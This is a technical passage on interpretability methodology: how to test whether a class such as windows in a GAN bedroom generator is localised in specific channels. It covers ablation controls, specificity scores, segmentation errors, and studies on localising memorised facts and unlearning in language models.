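Region-based measures compare the pixels themselves. Shi and colleagues used one to test the removal of a celebrity from a picture of two famous people. They start with the original picture *x* and find the target's face with a detector. A segmentation model then traces the face precisely, which gives a mask *M* that is 1 on the face and 0 elsewhere. They black out the same area in the original and in the edited picture *x*′, and compare what is left:

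LPIPSᵤ = LPIPS(*x* × (1 − *M*), *x*′ × (1 − *M*)).

A low score means the edit changed little outside the face. Their method scored lower than one rival for all three celebrities they erased, and lower than a second rival for two of them.

The score depends on the choice of mask. This mask covers only the face, so the target's clothes and hands count as parts of the picture that should not change. If the edit replaces a politician with a stranger in a different jacket, the change of jacket raises the score.

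For windows, a segmentation network could supply the mask, and the rest of the calculation would be the same. If a larger painting replaced a window, the parts outside the original window would count as damage, so masking the replacement too would make sense. Large windows would also make an edit look less damaging than it was, because the blacked-out area is identical in both pictures and lowers the average difference. In an invented example where the visible part of the room differs by 0.2, a window covering 10 per cent of the picture gives a score of roughly 0.18, and one covering half of it gives about 0.10. Dividing the score by the visible share of the picture would mostly correct this.

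The measure does not assess what replaces the removed object, so a grey smear in place of a window would score as well as a convincing wall. *VibeEdit* (2026), an image-editing benchmark, covers this with a checklist. A vision-language model checks that the object is gone, that the area looks natural, without holes, smears or repeated texture, and that no outline or shadow remains.

### The light from a missing window

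Requiring everything outside the object to stay the same is too strict. *PICABench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) argues that removing an object should also remove its shadow, its reflections and its interactions with nearby objects. *FreeDeshadow* (2026) points out that these effects may be some distance from the object.

A window can affect how most of a room looks. Take a bedroom with one window, a patch of sunlight on the floor and a lit lamp. If an ablation removes the window and the sunlight, the floor gets darker and a region-based measure records damage. If the sunlight stays, the score is better but the picture makes less sense. The lamp's glow should stay either way. *EffectLearner* (2026), which removes objects from video, has to make the same distinction. It is instructed to work out first whether the object emits, blocks or reflects light, and then to separate the object's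 effect from that of other light sources.

Comparing the ablated picture with a physically motivated edit is one way to estimate how much change is legitimate. *GeoRemover* (2025) first removes an object from a map of the scene's depth, then renders a new picture from the altered geometry, so that shadows and reflections can change too. If ablation and GeoRemover darken the floor by a similar amount, the darkening is probably not damage. But GeoRemover is a trained network and can make mistakes, and removing a window changes the depth map much less than removing a chair does.

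Changes in what an object is or where it sits are easier to judge, because losing daylight can make a chair darker but cannot turn it into a stool or move it across the room. Comparing object labels outside the window area before and after switching off the parts would detect damage that a brightness change could not explain, provided the segmentation network still worked well on darker pictures.

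Clear damage to the rest of the image can come from how the experimenter changed the components, not just from choosing the wrong ones. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders reliably locate an object in a diffusion model's activations, but that changing the features directly often causes severe visual flaws, which they trace to activations unlike those the model normally produces. The pictures were much cleaner when they used the features only to locate the object, then replaced the activations there with ones from patches without it. A similar problem may explain why SAeUron heavily damaged images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it multiplied features by negative numbers.

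To check for damage to the rest of the image, an experimenter could switch off the window channels in pictures of conference rooms without windows and compare each picture with its original. These rooms have no window or daylight from one to lose, so any moved chair or missing lamp would be damage. Little or no change would be weaker evidence that switching off the channels is harmless, because they may be almost inactive in those rooms and still affect the curtains or furniture when a window is present. For rooms with windows, the experimenter would have to compare the results with those from switching off 20 equally active channels that do not match windows.

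## How to test a claim that a class is located in particular components

Comparing window channels with equally active channels guards against mistaking the general effect of disturbing a layer for an effect on windows. A localisation claim can fail in several other ways. The table lists seven tests and the error each can expose.

| Test | Error it can expose |
|---|---|
| Switch off random channels that are equally active | Any disturbance of that size removes windows |
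| Switch off channels chosen for another class, such as beds | The search finds channels that affect the whole room |
| Choose the channels on some pictures and measure on others | The channels only looked important by chance |
| Try zero, an average value and values from another picture | Windows vanish because zero is abnormal |
| Switch off larger and larger sets | Spare channels hide the effect of a small set |
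| Force the channels on | Windows need the channels, but the channels do not bring windows about |
| Keep only the chosen channels | Other channels do much of the work |

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, propose scores for several of these tests. Let *M* measure the behaviour in question, such as the share of pictures with a window, and let *S* be the chosen components. Then

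necessity = 1 − *M*(*S* off) / *M*(normal),

sufficiency = *M*(only *S* on) / *M*(normal),

specificity = change in the target class / total change in the target and control classes,

where a rise and a fall both count as positive changes.

The ski-resort experiment by Bau and colleagues on a scene-recognition network provides figures for the first two. Accuracy was 81.4 per cent normally, 53.5 per cent without the top 20 channels and 77.7 per cent with only those 20, so necessity was 34 per cent and sufficiency was 95 per cent.

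Both scores mislead here because guessing is right half the time. A network that could no longer recognise ski resorts at all would still score 61 per cent for sufficiency, and its necessity score could not exceed 39 per cent. If we measure the network's ability as its accuracy above 50 per cent, removing the 20 channels destroyed 89 per cent of that ability, and keeping only those 20 preserved 88 per cent. A window count needs a similar correction if the segmentation network sometimes detects windows that are not there.

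The effect was also specific. With the 20 channels off, accuracy across all 365 types of scene fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. With only those 20 on, it fell to 2.1 per cent, so the 20 channels were of little use for most other scenes. Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for every type of scene, choosing 20 channels each time. Removing those channels left an average accuracy of 53.0 per cent on the scene they were chosen for, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points.

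Even so, "ski-resort channels" is a loose description, because the four most important ones match snow, mountains, houses and trees, which also appear in other scenes. The network seems to recognise a ski resort from a combination of features, and a generator could build a window in a similar way.

The specificity score depends on the choice of control classes. Suppose an ablation lowers windows by 60 points, curtains by 10, and beds and lamps by 5 each. Its specificity is 60/80, or 75 per cent. Adding 20 control classes that each change by one point, perhaps through noise, lowers the score to 60 per cent even though the ablation is the same.

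### Choosing a fair comparison

Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the chosen components with random sets of the same size. To match the sets for activity too, an experimenter could pair each window channel with another channel that has about the same average squared activity in pictures with windows. One such set could be unusual, so the experimenter should draw many. If the chosen set were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than all 99 others.

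Random channels may still be too easy a comparison, because channels that match any object might matter more to the whole picture than channels that match none. Running the same search for beds tests this. If switching off the bed channels also removes the windows, the search has probably found channels that the whole room depends on.

Choosing and testing channels on the same pictures can make them appear to have an effect when they have none. Suppose that none of 512 channels affects windows, and that noise gives their measured effects a standard deviation of one percentage point. The 20 channels with the largest measured effects would each appear to reduce windows by about 2.2 percentage points, or more than 40 points if added together. On new pictures, their average effect would be close to zero. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in the ski-resort experiment by ranking channels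 on the training photographs and measuring accuracy on others. For a generator, using separate lists of random numbers for choosing and testing is enough.

### What to put in place of the channels

If windows vanish when the channels are set to zero but not when they are set to ordinary values, the likely cause is the abnormal input to the later layers. Setting each channel to its average value is less abnormal, but it might leave the windows in place even if the channels help produce them. When nearly every bedroom has a window, those windows raise the average value of a window channel. Averaging only over places without a window avoids this.

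The experimenter could also copy the channels' maps from a bedroom with no window. The copied values all occurred together in a real run, although they may not suit the other channels in the new picture. Barez and colleagues call this kind of swap an interchange test. If the claim is right, the output should follow the copied values, so copying the maps from a bedroom with a window should add a window to a bedroom that has none.

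### Larger sets and compensation

Switching off channels one at a time misses any that can substitute for each other. Suppose switching off one set of channels removes the windows from 5 per cent of pictures, switching off a second set removes them from another 5 per cent, and switching off both removes them from 80 per cent. In the extra 70 per cent, either set was enough to produce a window. Switching off larger and larger sets would reveal such substitutes through a sudden drop in windows once few of them remain.

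Later components can also compensate for a loss, as backup parts do in some language models, so a simple ablation can understate what a component contributes. Jonas and Kording mention a related problem in neuroscience, where other regions of a brain can take over from a damaged one. Brains do this partly by changing, but a generator's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so its later layers compensate only because the altered input changes what they compute.

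To test for compensation, an experimenter could record a suspected backup component's normal values and hold it at those values while the channels are off. If the windows disappear only when the backup is held fixed, the backup was compensating. This test works only for a narrowly chosen component, because holding an entire later layer at its normal values would restore the original picture, including the windows.

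### Forcing channels on and keeping only a few

In the toy circuit, a window needs both an outer wall and daylight. Forcing on the wall component alone adds no window, so this test can distinguish a component that is only necessary from one that is enough by itself.

Forcing has its own weakness, which Wang and Veitch (2025) demonstrated in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* on a language model with 1,024 attention heads. They started with an established method that selects the 16 heads whose activity best separates true answers from false ones, then shifts their activity towards the true answers. The method made the model more truthful but worked much less well on 16 random heads, which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is located in the selected heads.

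The advantage disappeared when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the selected one, and both did about as well as training that could adjust every head. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each as effective as adjusting every head. None of the five had stood out in the original selection.

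The original comparison had favoured the selected heads because the method used the same activity to choose the heads and to design the edit. The GAN experiments have a similar bias. To force a channel on, they set it to its average value where windows appear. For an unrelated channel, that average is probably close to its usual value, so forcing random channels to their own averages would be a weak control. A stricter control would use a search to choose the values for the random channels too. If the random channels could then add windows just as well, success in adding windows would be weak evidence of which channels the generator normally uses.

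The interchange test is also a way to keep only the chosen channels in a generator without destroying the room. Copying 20 channels from a bedroom with a window into a bedroom without one is the same as keeping those 20 and replacing the other 492 with values from the windowless room. If a window appears, the 20 channels were enough to produce it in an otherwise intact bedroom.

### When the segmentation network is wrong

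All these tests depend on counting windows correctly. In the 2018 study, an older GAN trained on bedrooms produced distorted pictures that the segmentation network mislabelled, so some of the GAN's channels appeared to match sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues calculated an FID for each channel from the pictures in which it was most active. Ignoring channels with an FID of 55 or more removed the spurious labels.

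That filter would not protect an ablation experiment, where switching off perfectly good channels can cause the distortion. Let *p* be the true share of pictures with a window, *s* the share of those that the segmentation network detects, and *e* the share of windowless pictures in which it wrongly reports one. The measured share is

*q* = *sp* + *e*(1 − *p*).

Suppose that 90 per cent of pictures have a window, and that the network detects a window in 95 per cent of those pictures (*s*) and wrongly detects one in 2 per cent of the rest (*e*). It then detects windows in 85.7 per cent of all pictures. If an ablation distorts the pictures so that *s* falls to 50 per cent, the measured share drops to 45.2 per cent, even though the ablation removed no windows.

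Rearranging the equation gives a correction,

*p* = (*q* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*),

but *s* and *e* have to come from people's judgements of the ablated pictures. Error rates from ordinary pictures would leave the mistake in place.

The 2018 study asked people to describe what 512 living-room channels responded to, and the results were mostly reassuring. People agreed on a word for 201 channels, and the segmentation method gave 154 of those a confident label. Raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels. One of the other 47 channels responded to white bars along the top and bottom of the picture, which the segmentation network had no label for. An ablation could add such bars to every room without changing any object count much.

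### Inferring location from damage

Even with a good window count, a component may seem specific to windows only because few other things were tested. Jonas and Kording found this problem in their simulated games chip. Of its 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference to any of the three games when removed, 1,560 stopped all three, and the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A transistor whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong would get a perfect specificity score, because the only controls were Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording doubt that such patterns would hold for other games.

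"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that removing transistors from a chip would be more informative if the chip were doing something simpler, such as repeating one arithmetic operation. In an image generator, the closest equivalent is to choose control classes that share simple properties with windows. Paintings and mirrors are also framed rectangles, and lamps are also bright. If an ablation removes windows, paintings and mirrors but leaves lamps and beds, the ablated channels may be involved in producing framed rectangles. With only lamps and beds as controls, those channels would have looked specific to windows.

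Damage can still show where a function is located when a machine has separate modules. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable about brain research, a neuropsychologist examines computers damaged by hammer blows. Those with faulty displays all have damage to the video card, and she correctly concludes that a computer needs the card to display video, though she still does not know how the card works. Jonas and Kording also accept that removing larger pieces, such as a whole graphics chip, might roughly separate a machine's functions.

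The disagreement therefore depends largely on how modular a generator is, and researchers cannot assume the answer before running an ablation. The scene-recognition results suggest considerable modularity in one layer of one network, because small sets of channels were both necessary and nearly sufficient. The bedroom generator offers less support for modularity, because windows persisted in its images after the ablation.

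### Does a location predict where to edit?

If a network stores something in a particular layer, editing that layer should be a good way to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model, completed correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to measure how strongly each layer restored the right answer. They then edited different layers to make the model give a false answer and checked whether the edits worked best where tracing had found the strongest effect.

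Tracing was almost no help in predicting how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in the edits' success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent. At layer 6, where this kind of edit is usually made, edits tended to be slightly less successful when tracing effects were stronger. Locating facts by zeroing activations, much as the GAN studies do, gave similar results.

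One reason to discount the headline figure is that the average success score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried other kinds of edit, including one that erased the true answer instead of inserting a false one. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, which left more for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

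Hase and colleagues argue that tracing measures where information is present as the model runs, whereas an edit depends on where a change can override that information. As an explanation, they suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". They do not conclude that tracing is wrong.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), also about language models, offers a partial reply. It distinguishes the layers that look up a fact from the later parts that extract the answer, and argues that edits should target the lookup. If an edit blocks only the extraction, the fact remains in the model and might still be retrieved another way. On this view, location may matter more for whether an edit lasts than for whether it changes the immediate answer, which is mainly what Hase and colleagues measured.

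Basu and colleagues' edit to Stable Diffusion's text encoder is a counterexample, since it worked best at the layer that tracing had identified. The finding about GPT-J therefore may not hold for every model, but it is a strong reason to test each time whether tracing identifies the layer where editing works best.

### Planting the answer in advance

Most experiments have no independent record of which components hold the class. Comparing two search methods shows only whether they agree, and both could be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by training chosen weights to hold a piece of information, then testing whether a search finds those weights. The main examples come from language models.

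In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used 156 descriptions of things that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each description, they picked a small random share of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and trained only the weights attached to those neurons until the model had memorised the text. They then ran five search methods to look for those neurons.

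All five methods did far better than chance. When the planted text used 0.1 per cent of the neurons and each method could select 0.5 per cent, the best method found over 80 per cent of the planted neurons in three of four models. Random guessing would find about 0.5 per cent. But most of the neurons the best method selected were still wrong, because it could select five times as many as the text used.

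Chang and colleagues also tested text that the models had memorised during ordinary training, whose true location in the models is unknown. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model with 6.9 billion weights lost when the researchers switched off 0.5 per cent of its neurons.

| How they chose the neurons | Loss on the target text | Loss on other memorised text |
|---|---|---|
| best method on planted text | 57.7 | 14.7 |
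| a method based on gradients | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| at random | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The methods that erased more of the target text also tended to damage more of the other texts. In a smaller model, switching off the neurons for one postal address sometimes damaged other addresses. This could mean either that the search was imprecise or that related texts share neurons, and the experiment does not show which.

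Ranking neurons by the effect of removing each one alone did not give the best set to remove together. Spreading the removals over many layers erased the target better than removing the same number from any one layer except the first, where removals also badly damaged the other texts. A search confined to one layer, as in the GAN experiments, could therefore miss much of what produces a class.

A newer test gave worse results. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted invented people's personal details in language models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and trained each group's details into only its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then used several erasure methods to try to remove the details of three groups, and checked which weights changed.

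Boglioni and colleagues' precision score is the chance that a randomly chosen planted weight shows more sign of targeted change than a randomly chosen weight from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the main test, on email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method scored 0.515, but it suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method they had given the location of the planted weights, which had a precision score of 0.915. An erasure can therefore succeed while changing mostly the wrong weights.

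Boglioni and colleagues then trained the models further on other people's details and prompted them for the erased email addresses. The models leaked the fewest addresses when the erasure method had been given the location. For phone numbers and driving licence numbers, however, that method was no more resistant to the further training than the best ordinary method.

The two planting studies differ enough to explain much of the contrast. Chang and colleagues scored methods built to find neurons, and planted one text in each model by training only a few neurons. Boglioni and colleagues scored the weights that erasure methods changed, scattered what they planted over individual weights, and combined the planting with ordinary training that could change every weight. A search that fails to find a planted location deserves little trust. But both studies planted concentrated locations, which natural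 training may never produce, so a search that finds them could still fail on windows.

### A full test for bedroom windows

Suppose two research teams each propose 40 channels in the fourth layer as the source of windows in a bedroom generator. Team A searched for channels that jointly affect windows. Team B ranked channels by how much zeroing each one alone lowered the segmentation network's window count.

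An independent experimenter generates 20,000 bedroom images that neither team has used. Windows appear in 90 per cent of them and beds in 96 per cent. The experimenter sets the pass marks before running any test, although Barez and colleagues warn that such thresholds are partly arbitrary. All the numbers below are invented.

| Test | Needed to pass | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures with windows, set at zero | at most 20% | 12% | 9% |
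| Same test, with people judging the pictures | at most 20% | 14% | 34% |
| Windows, set at its average away from windows | at most 20% | 16% | 58% |
| Windows, set copied from a windowless bedroom | at most 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Windows, equally active random channels at zero | at least 80% | 86% | 41% |
| Windows, bed channels from the same search at zero | at least 80% | 85% | 24% |
| Pictures with beds, set at zero | at least 90% | 94% | 57% |
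| Windows appearing when set is copied into windowless bedrooms | at least 60% | 72% | 11% |
| Windows, best 40 channels outside the set at zero | at least 70% | 79% | 13% |
| Overlap (IoU) between sets from repeated searches | at least 0.6 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

Set B does best on the first line, the result a simple ablation study would report. But people still see windows in 34 per cent of its pictures, so part of its success came from distortion that confused the segmentation network. When its channels are set to ordinary values instead of zero, most of the windows stay. Switching off equally active random channels also removes many windows. Nearly four in ten pictures also lose their bed. Set B seems to consist of channels that the whole picture depends on.

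Team B's method finds much the same channels in every search because it repeats the same mistake, so the high overlap between searches does not show that it found the right ones.

Set A passes every test. To check the set's size as well, the experimenter switches off Team A's top 20 channels, then 40, then 80. Windows remain in 44, 12 and 10 per cent of pictures respectively. The small drop from 40 to 80 channels suggests that a larger set would add little. The people judging the pictures can check whether the remaining windows are small or of an unusual type.

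A set of channels in the fifth layer might pass the same tests. That would not contradict the result for set A, because the fourth-layer channels could produce windows through the fifth-layer ones. To test this, the experimenter could switch off set A while holding the fifth-layer set at its normal values. If most of the windows came back, set A would be working mainly through that later set.
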